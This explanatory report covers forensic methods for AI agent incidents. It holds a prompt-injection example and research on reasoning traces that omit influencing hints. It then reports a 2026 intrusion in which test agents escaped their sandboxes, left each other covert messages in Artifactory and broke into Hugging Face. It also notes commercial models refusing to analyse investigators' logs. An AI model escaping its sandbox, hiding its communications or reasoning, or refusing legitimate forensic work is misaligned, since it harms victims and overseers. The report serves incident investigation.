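# Forensic standards for incidents involving AI agents, and why none has been agreed

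## What an investigator needs to know after an agent incident

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and run code, and move data between systems. An agent incident occurs when an agent's actions cause harm or nearly do, whether an outsider attacked the agent, a user misused it, or it acted without instruction. An investigator then has to establish what the agent did, in what order, on whose instruction, and why.

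Investigators of ordinary computer break-ins have had official guides for about twenty years. For agent incidents, governments, standards bodies, researchers and security firms have proposed parts of a method, but as of December 2026 they have not agreed on one. There is no common format for the evidence or for the log of an agent's steps, and the people who study these incidents do not always describe them in the same terms.

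### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes the model its inputs, runs the actions the model requests and returns the results. Each request, for instance to run a command or query a database, is a tool call. Before every step, the harness assembles the context, which is everything the model receives as input for that step: the operator's standing instructions, the user's message, any documents the harness has retrieved and the results of earlier tool calls. The model may also write a reasoning trace, which is text produced before an answer or action, though this text may not reflect what drove the choice. The cycle often repeats many times without a person approving each step.

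A company might use an agent to answer support tickets, running the harness itself and renting the model from another firm. At 10:00:00 the agent reads a ticket containing an outsider's planted instruction to export a customer file. At 10:00:04 the agent issues a tool call to export the file, and at 10:00:05 an outside storage service sends it. This is prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider plants instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. It can work because the ticket and the company's own instructions both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably determine which to follow.

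Three organisations hold the records of those five seconds.

| Holder | Records it may have | What they establish on their own |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The ticket; the harness's log of tool calls and results, if someone switched it on; the agent's instructions, retrieved documents, settings and permissions | The agent opened the ticket and then requested the export |
| The model provider | The text that arrived at its servers and the text that went back, for as long as it keeps them; the exact model version and settings | What the model received and what it returned |
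| The storage service | An access log with the account, the file and the time | The agent's account fetched the file at 10:00:05 |

The storage service has no record of the ticket, and the provider may never learn that the file left. Even the one-second gap between request and delivery is accurate only if the company's and the storage service's clocks were synchronized.

### The established guides

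Digital forensics means collecting, preserving, analysing and reporting digital evidence so that the findings withstand challenge. Incident response overlaps with it but aims first to stop the harm. Responders detect an incident, contain it and restore what it damaged. The two aims can conflict. A responder at the company would want to switch the support agent off within minutes, but if the harness held the context only in memory, doing so would destroy the best record of what the agent had read.

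*Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006) addressed this conflict long before AI agents existed. The guide, Special Publication 800-86 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for a containment strategy that reduces the risk while keeping the evidence intact wherever possible. It divides forensic work into four phases. During collection, the investigator identifies, labels and copies data from every relevant source. During examination, they extract the few items that matter, perhaps five records from a firewall log of millions. During analysis, they draw conclusions from those items or decide that the data do not yet support one. During reporting, they set out the findings and often the methods used.

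An investigator can rarely copy everything, so Kent and colleagues suggest ranking sources by their likely value, the effort of getting them and their volatility, which is how easily the data disappear. Forensic investigators often follow the order of volatility, collecting first whatever will vanish soonest, so memory comes before disk and disk before archive. Evidence that may go before a court or a disciplinary panel also needs a chain of custody, a documented history of who held it and what they did to it. The analyst works on a copy and compares digital fingerprints of the copy and the original to show that they match. If it isn't yet clear whether a case will need this care, Kent and colleagues recommend preserving the evidence by default.

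In the latest revision of SP 800-61, NIST's separate guide to incident response, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) removed the how-to detail of earlier editions because it now changes too often, and varies too much between technologies, for one static document. The new edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, instead lists outcomes under six headings from NIST's broader Cybersecurity Framework, three for preparation (govern, identify and protect) and three for the response itself (detect, respond and recover). The guide also recommends that contracts with service providers define the provider's duties, how information flows between the parties and who has authority to act. The company in the example would need such terms with both its model provider and its storage service.

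Logs have their own guide, SP 800-92, *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (Kent and Souppaya, 2006), written in the same year as the forensic guide. According to a summary on the mailing list Information Security News, it covers the equipment and planning that organisations need to generate, transmit, store, analyse and dispose of log data. A draft replacement, *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), covers only planning and deliberately avoids recommendations on the details. Scarfone and Souppaya asked reviewers whether it should address new technologies, including generative AI. In March 2026 NIST still listed the 2006 guide as final and the replacement as a draft.

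The international standards come from ISO and IEC, two bodies that publish jointly on information technology. *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (ISO/IEC 27037, 2012) covers the early handling of evidence but not its analysis. Its indicative list of devices includes hard drives, floppy disks, mobile phones, navigation systems and security cameras. *Incident investigation principles and processes* (ISO/IEC 27043, 2015) covers the whole investigation, from preparation before any incident to the closing of the case, with documentation and custody maintained throughout. One of its basic principles is repeatability, meaning that two investigators of similar skill, working under similar conditions, should get the same result. ISO reviewed and confirmed this standard in 2020.

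All this still applies to agents, up to a point. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, accept that the older guides already handle volatile evidence, evidence in several places and chain of custody. They object that the guides do not describe in detail what an AI system leaves behind: prompts, retrieved context, records of tool calls, model weights, and settings that change while the system is running. Theirs is a position paper, and they have not tested their proposed framework on a body of real investigations. The older guides do support their objection, though. Kent and colleagues sort evidence into files, operating systems, network traffic and applications. An agent's context could pass through all four, and an investigator working from those categories could still fail to ask for it.

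The guides are also written on the assumption that a trail ends close to a user account. In an example that Kent and colleagues give, a network alarm leads to a machine, the machine's audit log leads to a user account, and another log may show what that user did. If the suspect is human, the investigator then mainly has to show who was at the keyboard. In the support-agent case, the investigator reaches the agent's account almost at once but learns very little from it, because the account had permission to export files and the request was valid. Everything in dispute happened earlier, between the ticket and the tool call.

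### What ordinary logs leave open

The ticket system shows that the agent opened the ticket at 10:00:00, but not what the model read. The harness may have shortened the ticket, added the customer's history, retrieved a help page or carried over text from an earlier conversation. Unless the harness or the provider saved the exact context sent to the model, the investigator has to rebuild it from parts that may have changed since. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the assembled context as the second most short-lived of nine kinds of AI evidence, behind the working memory of the chips that run the model. They note that without logging, the context usually disappears when the request ends.

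Suppose the company did save it. The investigator can now see that the tool call came four seconds after the planted text, but not what caused it. The planted text may have prompted the export, but the company's standing instructions may have allowed exports on request, an employee's earlier message may still have been in the context, or the model may have misread an ordinary complaint. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through a comparable case, in which a financial firm's assistant makes an unauthorised transaction, and find at least five plausible causes: corrupted training data, a tampered document in the retrieval store, prompt injection, a model update and weak controls on the transaction tool. They also want investigators to consider that there may have been no attack, and that a model working correctly did the damage. Kent and colleagues already ask analysts to try to prove or disprove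 each plausible explanation.

The details of the tool call would help distinguish between the explanations. If the call contains a file number that appears in the planted text and nowhere else in the context, coincidence is unlikely. A log that records only the names and times of tool calls would not include that number.

An investigator can give the agent the same ticket again, but it may behave differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list factors that can affect a repeat run, including randomness in how the model picks its words, the model version, the state of the retrieval store and the tools, and unannounced changes by the provider. A single rerun, whether harmless or harmful, therefore can't establish whether the planted text caused the incident.

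Many reruns are better than one. If the company runs the ticket twenty times with the planted text and gets six exports, then twenty times without it and gets none, that is good evidence that the text can cause an export in the current system. To apply this finding to what happened at 10:00:04, the investigator has to assume that the provider is still serving the same model under the same conditions, which someone who doesn't have the model itself usually cannot check.

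The repeatability that ISO/IEC require applies to the investigation, so an agent's variable behavior does not rule it out. Two analysts with the same saved context and tool-call records can reach the same finding even if the agent never behaves the same way twice, but they need those records. If a conventional program has no log, an investigator can often run a preserved copy and see what it does. Rerunning an agent is a weak substitute for a log, so far more depends on what the company chose to record before the incident.

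### What a common approach would have to fix

Agreement would have to cover four separate things: an investigation procedure, a list of evidence to keep, a record format and a vocabulary.

The procedure specifies who does what, and when. At the company, it might require staff to save the harness's memory before stopping the agent, and to ask the provider for its records before they expire. The established guides already supply most of this, and they are general enough to help here, since none of the four phases in SP 800-86 depends on the evidence coming from a hard drive.

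ISO/IEC are just as general about what evidence to collect. They tell organisations to plan, before an incident, what data they will gather, but do not prescribe the particulars. For the support agent, a sensible list would include the exact context at each step, every tool call with its full contents and result, the model version and settings, and the permissions in force at the time. Keeping any of this costs money. Saved contexts also hold customers' messages and personal details, so a company that keeps all of them has created another store of sensitive data that someone could steal. Deciding how much to keep means weighing cost and privacy as well as forensic needs, which makes it harder to agree on than a procedure.

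A record format determines how each item is written down, so that one party's records fit another's. The natural unit is an execution log, a time-ordered record of an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and results. Many companies have something close to it in their telemetry, the records that software emits as it runs, but engineers usually design telemetry for finding faults. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that operators do not treat such records as evidence that someone may challenge. In the example, the harness might identify the export by a session number, the provider by a request number and the storage service by an account name. Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to match the three records by time, which is difficult if the agent was handling forty tickets at that moment. A format also does not replace the list of evidence, because a company could adopt an excellent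 format and still leave the context field empty.

NIST's own staff were still trying out categories for AI incidents in May 2026, although vocabulary sounds like the easiest of the four to settle. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), which presented plans for new incident guidance, separated attacks on an AI system from harm that results from its misuse or malfunction. At the same workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) described roles that AI can play in an incident: victim, deceiver or force-multiplier. The two schemes are compatible, but the support agent doesn't fit neatly into either, because it was the victim of a prompt injection and also exported the file. Two organisations could file the same event under different headings and never find each other's reports.

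The term "AI forensics" has two meanings. In much of the literature, it means using AI to help investigators, for example by sorting or recovering evidence from a seized computer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean investigating AI systems themselves.

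## What laboratory studies recover from an agent's traces

Some of the evidence an investigator needs may already be on the machine, because agents save files in order to work. Researchers can test how much is there by running an agent in a laboratory, where they know what they asked it to do and can compare its traces with what happened. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) did this in *Foundations for Agentic AI Investigations from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw*, which they believe is the first forensic analysis of a personal AI assistant.

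OpenClaw is open-source software that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging services such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It can send email, control a web browser, manage a calendar and run commands on the machine. Its harness runs continuously on the user's computer, while the language model often belongs to an outside provider.

### How the researchers found the traces

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose entire disk researchers can copy at any moment. They read the source code to learn where the program might store data, then turned to differential analysis, which works as follows:

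1. Save a complete copy, or image, of the disk.
2. Perform one action, such as sending the agent a message.
3. Save a second image.
4. Compare the two images with software that lists every file that has appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamps.
5. Filter out changes that the operating system makes in the background.
6. Open the remaining files and check their contents against the known inputs.

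Gruber and Hilgert took an image of the machine's disk before and after each action, and used the second image as the starting point for the next action. They began with a machine that did not yet have OpenClaw, then worked through installation, set-up, text and voice messages, calendar entries and the creation of subagents, which are helper agents that carry out tasks for the main one. Because they did only one thing between any two images, they could link a changed file to a particular action with some confidence. The method finds only what is written to disk, and they did not examine the machine's memory or network traffic.

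### What was on the disk

Nearly all the agent's data was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory, and different files answered different questions.

| Question | Main files | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which model, settings and permissions did the agent have? | The configuration file and its backups; files describing the agent's role and limits | The settings between one backup and the next |
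| What information did it have? | Daily memory notes, a longer-term memory file, a profile of the user | Which version of each file the model received at a given step |
| Who communicated with it, and about what? | Session transcripts, channel settings, a folder of received images and voice notes | How much of the transcript the user could see |
| What did it do? | Session transcripts, runtime logs | What happened at outside services |
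| Did it act without a request? | Definitions and run histories of scheduled tasks, records of subagents | Why it chose a particular action |

The session transcripts were the richest source because a single file held the messages, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and the results. Each tool call has an identifier, the tool's name and the full arguments the model supplied, such as a file name or a recipient. The result has the same identifier, along with the output, the time and an error marker. In the support-agent case, such a transcript would show which customer file the agent requested. Deleting a conversation in OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from an index, so its contents remain.

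The runtime logs repeat the identifiers of tool calls in the transcript, so an investigator can compare the two. If a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. The check is limited because both files are on a machine where the agent may be able to run commands. This is one reason to have separate software record the agent's actions.

A transcript can mislead a reader who does not know the program. When the main agent delegates a task, its instruction appears in the subagent's transcript under the label "user", as though a person had typed it. The investigator has to follow the session identifiers back to the main agent to find out where the instruction came from. The transcript may also contain far more than the user saw. With some models, OpenClaw forwards only the final text, without the reasoning or the details of tool calls, so a warning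 in the transcript does not prove that anyone had a chance to read it.

### What was missing or short-lived

Even with the whole disk, Gruber and Hilgert could only approximate the context the model had received. OpenClaw sometimes saves a report on its standing instructions, including the names and lengths of the memory files it inserted. The report may be missing or describe only the latest state, and it omits the full tool descriptions sent to the model.

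One suggested method is to recover older versions of memory files from the transcript, which records what the agent read from those files and wrote to them. This won't work if the user edited a file directly. In long conversations, OpenClaw replaces earlier material with a summary. The transcript marks where this happened, but an investigator who overlooks the marker could wrongly assume that the model still had the original text.

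Other evidence can disappear within a day. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old when the program starts or when someone changes the logging settings. Restarting the agent two days after an incident could therefore destroy the relevant log, which might still exist if the agent had kept running. Entries in the register of subagents become due for removal even sooner, by default 60 minutes after OpenClaw creates them.

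Other agents have these gaps too. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of research on capturing and analysing agents' records, lists whether the evidence is sufficient among the field's open challenges.

Conditions in the OpenClaw study were unusually favorable. Gruber and Hilgert controlled the machine and could read its whole disk, and investigators without that access would recover much less. Gruber and Hilgert tested one version of the program on one operating system, Debian 13 Linux, and did not measure how long the files survive in ordinary use. OpenClaw's code changed quickly during the study, so another version may store its records somewhere else.

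### Five kinds of evidence

From these findings, Gruber and Hilgert built a taxonomy with five "planes", each covering one aspect of an agent:

- **Reasoning & Cognition:** the reasoning traces that the model produced.
- **Identity & Configuration:** the agent's settings, role and permissions, which determine what it could do.
- **Knowledge & Recall:** information that built up while the agent was running, such as memory notes and the user's profile.
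- **Communication & I/O:** messages to and from the agent, the channels that carried them and what each party could see.
- **Actions & Effects:** tool calls, their results and the changes they made.

The five planes overlap. A transcript contributes to all of them, while a scheduled task belongs to two, because its definition is part of the configuration and its run history is a record of actions. The taxonomy is most useful as a checklist. For example, it would prompt an investigator to ask for the agent's memory notes, which are easy to miss when using the older guides' categories.

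To see whether the planes suit other systems, Gruber and Hilgert sorted traces that other researchers had published. Dragonas and colleagues had listed traces from the ChatGPT mobile app. *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen* (Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues, 2024) listed those from AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building teams of agents. Every AI-specific trace in both inventories fitted one of the five planes.

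The comparison provides less support than it appears to, because it tested only three of the five planes. The planes for reasoning and for actions, which matter most for agents, were effectively empty in both cases. Gruber and Hilgert call the comparison preliminary and say that someone needs to examine other agents directly.

They also published a machine-readable list of OpenClaw's traces, in the format of an existing public repository of forensic artifacts. Each entry gives the trace's name, its significance and the file paths where a tool should look. Their own software uses the study's results to merge logs, transcripts and configuration changes into one timeline. The list saves new investigators from rediscovering where OpenClaw stores its traces. However, it does not make another agent's records compatible with OpenClaw's, and it needs updating whenever the developers move a file.

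### Earlier studies

The AutoGen study dates from an earlier stage of the technology, but it shows how few traces an agent can leave. Walker and colleagues ran two agents on a Windows 10 virtual machine, both using OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They set three tasks: write a program that counts prime numbers, write a marketing email for car insurance, and give examples of C++ code that might crash a program. They recorded network traffic throughout, stopped the agents after three messages, then saved the machine's disk and memory. They restored the machine to its original state before the next task.

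Walker and colleagues could tell from the disk that someone had installed AutoGen, and when. The network traffic showed connections to outside servers, but encryption hid the contents. Pieces of the model's responses sometimes remained in memory, though not consistently from one task to the next. Walker and colleagues concluded that it would be difficult to attribute a given output to a particular machine, and they could not establish whether a person or an agent had written a given prompt. Gruber and Hilgert describe the AutoGen traces as enough to reconstruct the agents' behavior, a more favorable assessment than Walker and colleagues gave of their own results.

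Much of the difference between the two systems comes from what the developers chose to save. OpenClaw keeps its context between conversations in files, which an investigator can read afterwards. AutoGen's developers had deprecated its logging function by the version in the study, so most of the exchange existed only in memory. Walker and colleagues noted that restoring the function could capture a whole exchange, but only for users who had switched it on.

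In *Towards Large Language Model (LLM) Forensics Using LLM-based Invocation Log Analysis* (2024), Maxim Chernyshev and two colleagues proposed keeping invocation logs, which are records of the calls an application makes to a model. They then tested how well 13 language models could analyze logs of prompt-to-SQL attacks, in which an outsider's text leads the application's model to send a harmful query to a database. Some of the models were useful, depending on how much text they could take in and how much randomness their settings allowed.

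In their later and larger study, *When AI Investigates AI*, Chernyshev and his colleagues gave 12 models 1,046 simulated attack scenarios and asked them to identify compromised tasks and reconstruct timelines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet captured the important forensic details with 86% accuracy. When the models had to be more confident before reporting an attack, their reports were more precise, but they missed more attacks. A model's timeline can help an investigator find the relevant entries in a long log, but at this level of accuracy someone still has to check it against the log. The model may also give a different answer if it is run again, which is why the researchers include reproducibility and human oversight among their controls.

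### Why the same request can leave different traces

Gruber and Hilgert's main difficulty was that OpenClaw behaved differently from run to run, even when they held constant everything they could control. When asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of tasks that it checks periodically. An investigator who looked only at the scheduled jobs could wrongly conclude that nobody had asked for a reminder.

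Laboratory work has identified three causes of variation in an agent's traces between runs: randomness in the model's output, memory notes and other files that change the context, and outside services that respond differently at different times. The program's ordinary files, such as its configuration and credentials, stayed the same across runs, while what the model generated, including its memory notes and its sequence of tool calls, varied.

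In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) isolated the model's share of this variation by building ten simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. He gave six models 19 tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model, for a total of 1,140 runs. The randomness setting was 1.0, the default for most providers.

One of his measures compares the order in which two runs call their tools. It counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from one. If one run searches then sends, while another searches, reads then sends, one change separates them and the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average score across the experiment was 0.87.

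A second measure compares the arguments at each step by dividing the number that two calls share, with the same name and value, by the number of distinct arguments across both. If two calls have three arguments each and agree on two, there are four distinct arguments, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. The average was 0.69, falling to 0.52 for tasks with deliberately vague instructions. Steps where the runs called different tools scored zero, so the average also reflects the choice of tool.

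Yagubyan found that variation in the arguments an agent passed to its tools did not predict whether it completed its task, and he describes this variation as benign. Many of the differences were trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. But an agent can complete its task and still cause harm, and an investigator often needs to know exactly which file it exported or which address it wrote to. Those details can differ in a rerun even if it calls the same tools in the same order.

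When runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time, so later steps may have started from different material. An investigator who has the exact context from the disputed step can start the rerun there and avoid the earlier variation. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the precise scores may not hold for newer ones.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs by four models on 200 questions, or ten attempts per question for each model. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 2.3 different sequences of actions per question and Llama 3.1 70B produced 4.2. In 61 cases a model handled one of the hardest questions consistently, but in 52 of them its answers were wrong. Repeating the same action in every rerun therefore doesn't show that an agent was working properly at the time of the incident.

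A failed rerun is no reason to reject an agent's log. OpenClaw's transcript may record every tool call correctly even if the agent never makes the same calls again. Nor does a successful rerun prove that the log is unaltered, because someone can falsify the log of even a completely predictable program. To check the log, the investigator needs other records of the same events, such as the storage service's access log in the support-agent case.

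### How far a reasoning trace can explain a choice

Even an accurate and complete log may not show what caused an agent's action. The reasoning trace seems the obvious place to look for the cause, and Gruber and Hilgert consider it the closest available approximation to an agent's intent.

However, the trace saved to disk may be incomplete. OpenClaw saves whatever the model provider sends. Gruber and Hilgert report that the providers of current Claude and Gemini models return summaries and encrypted data instead of the full reasoning. They found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but an investigator cannot see what the provider left out.

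Even a full trace may omit what influenced the model. Researchers test this by planting an influence. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), they record the model's normal answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line in which a Stanford professor favors a different option. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer, and examine whether its reasoning reflects the hint. This resembles a small prompt injection, except that the researchers know what text they planted and what the model would have done without it.

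In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used hints to test larger models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models often failed to mention the hints that had influenced them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that they acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* also compares the reasoning of openly available models with their final answers. A keyword search found acknowledgement of the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. This suggests that an agent's reasoning trace is a better source than the explanation it gives the user. However, the difference between 87.5% and 25% shows how much the result depends on the models, the hints and the method of counting.

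Counting mentions is open to dispute. A model can mention a hint without relying on it, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* asserts that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Another approach is to alter the reasoning directly. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how researchers working with Claude models cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same, the written reasoning probably had little effect on it. These tests come closer to showing cause and effect, but an investigator can run them only on a model that accepts altered reasoning.

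There is some evidence that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three such models did substantially better than their conventional counterparts, though it used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. However, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites 2026 research that examined models' internal activity and found that some settled on an answer early and then kept producing reasoning, so an investigator would be reading deliberation that came after the choice.

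These experiments mostly use exam-style questions, so their percentages don't give the probability that a particular trace from a working agent is accurate. The experiments still justify treating what a trace mentions differently from what it leaves out. If the support agent's trace refers to the planted instruction, the investigator knows that the instruction reached the model and has good reason to suspect it. They can test that suspicion with the details of the tool call and repeated reruns. They should run the same tests even if the trace doesn't mention the instruction, because models in the hint experiments often left out what had changed their answer.

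## What investigations of real incidents found

Investigators of a real incident start from the damage and work backwards, often with only part of the evidence, whereas laboratory researchers know what they asked an agent to do. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Three separate investigations followed: one by Hugging Face, one by OpenAI, which had been running the agents, and one by a small team from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI.

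OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, using tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, and the other was an internal research model that accounted for most of the activity. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open route to the internet, but some got out through Artifactory, the service that supplied their software packages. They took over a sandbox belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base to enter Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, though nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do this.

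### How Hugging Face rebuilt the sequence

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by connecting several signals from a language model that sorts its security telemetry. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described an autonomous system that had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. The company could not say which model was responsible, and considered either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model without restrictions. Neither guess was right, because the models' developer had switched off their safeguards itself for a test.

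Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026) reproduced its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from the agents' logs on the outside sandbox, some of which it had retrieved while working to stop the intrusion. Its investigators linked the logged actions to shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) and to the agents' submissions to an evaluation. They then looked for matching entries in Hugging Face's own logs, particularly those from the machines that process datasets and the interface that outside programs use.

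Platform logs and sandbox logs each record events that the other misses. A platform log can show that a processing machine opened a dataset and returned passwords it should have kept secret. A sandbox log can show the commands that built the dataset and what the agents did with the passwords.

The sandbox logs also needed an independent check, because the agents had administrator-level control of that sandbox and could have changed what it recorded. An action that appears in both sets of logs is harder to dispute, although the agents had also gained extensive access to Hugging Face's systems. The company recovered 17,600 actions, but it retrieved only some of the sandbox logs, so the agents may have taken more.

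The number of actions agents take does not measure the harm they do. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* range from 1,130 actions on 13 July to 7,677 on 11 July, but Hugging Face found that most of the actions failed and led nowhere (Fortune, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune that whenever the agents made a destructive request to a cloud service, they included the setting "DryRun=True", which makes the service simulate the action without performing it. He took this as a sign that they were not trying to break things. A log with only the names of the requests would have left out this setting and made the agents look as if they were.

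Some of the evidence was misleading even though nobody had forged it. Rob T. Lee, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, summarised a post-mortem he had co-written. He described logs full of the agents' monologues and of benchmark code that resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence on a computer. Responders could not tell this code from real rootkits, so they rebuilt roughly a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. Lee concluded that rebuilding is better than reconstructing an attack path that an agent may partly have invented. This is sensible advice for recovery, but rebuilding a machine also erases any evidence that nobody has copied.

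### Why it used an open-weight model

Hugging Face turned to language models to read more than 17,000 events quickly. It first tried leading models through their commercial services. These models were Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

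Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machines, so no provider could refuse its requests. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside Hugging Face. The company now advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident.

GLM-5.2 helped decode most of the payloads (code the agents sent to run on other machines) that the agents had split into encrypted chunks. An investigator can check this work fairly easily, because a correctly decoded payload becomes a readable command. Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate genuine damage from decoy activity. Identifying decoys is harder to check because it requires judging an action's purpose, and a reviewer may have to reread much of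 the surrounding log to confirm that judgement.

Hugging Face said this approach took hours instead of the usual days. Its first disclosure did not give an error rate. As with the timelines in Chernyshev's experiments, someone still has to check the result against the logs.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI did not initially know that it had caused the intrusion. It says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, its monitoring software flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym.

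OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an account at an outside storage service, which the company calls Organization 1. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same sequence, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

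OpenAI treated the matching credentials only as a sign that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that it had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. Together, the three matches were strong evidence that the incident was the same.

The companies had no common log format or shared incident number. They were able to match their records because the same distinctive pieces of text appeared in both sets, and because both companies had kept them. OpenAI also knew of a possible victim to compare records with because of Hugging Face's public disclosure. They would have had much less to compare if Hugging Face had discarded the logs or OpenAI had deleted the files in the storage account without saving them.

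OpenAI could then examine records that Hugging Face had no access to. It traced agents' use of Artifactory as far back as April and found that they had been leaving each other notes there since May. It reviewed the reasoning and outputs from millions of past runs and found that cheating had increased during the training that contributed to the internal model. It also listed the main events with UTC times and reported that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings.

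One of OpenAI's comparisons is good evidence that hard or impossible tasks contributed to the agents' misbehavior. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been correctly solved by any model, despite many attempts. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. The comparison does not explain why some agents with such tasks joined in and others did not.

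Only OpenAI could report on its own earlier response. It acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to act sooner, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also noted. On 27 June, for example, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

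The third investigation involved outsiders. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked together at OpenAI for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models had taken part, what instructions the models had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards.

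Wijk and colleagues did not examine the message boards that agents had used during training in May, or the further compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They also left out how the behavior arose in training, how far the security breach extended, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether the company investigated properly. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm it.

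Their evidence came in two parts. The first was a copy of the main message board, which agents had created by writing messages into the names of folders in Artifactory. OpenAI said it made the copy on 20 July, the day its responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used to communicate. The copy held about 20 million entries. Wijk and colleagues worked with the 1.2 million that began with "zz", the agents' usual opening for a message, and from these identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

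The second part was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and full reasoning of one agent. OpenAI first provided about 285, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This search would tend to miss agents that had used the board for something else. For the third visit, OpenAI therefore searched for any agent that had accessed the main board during the incident and added the resulting 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

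Wijk and colleagues tested how complete this set was by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts captured a little over 90% of that activity, because many had small gaps, partly from resets of the agents' containers. This check was one of the most useful steps in the three investigations because it gives readers an estimate of how much is missing.

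OpenAI had stopped all use of the internal model on 25 July, so the investigators could not question it or run it again. OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. The shutdown made sense as a safety measure, but it ruled out testing a suspected cause by running the model repeatedly. Wijk and colleagues had to infer causes from the records.

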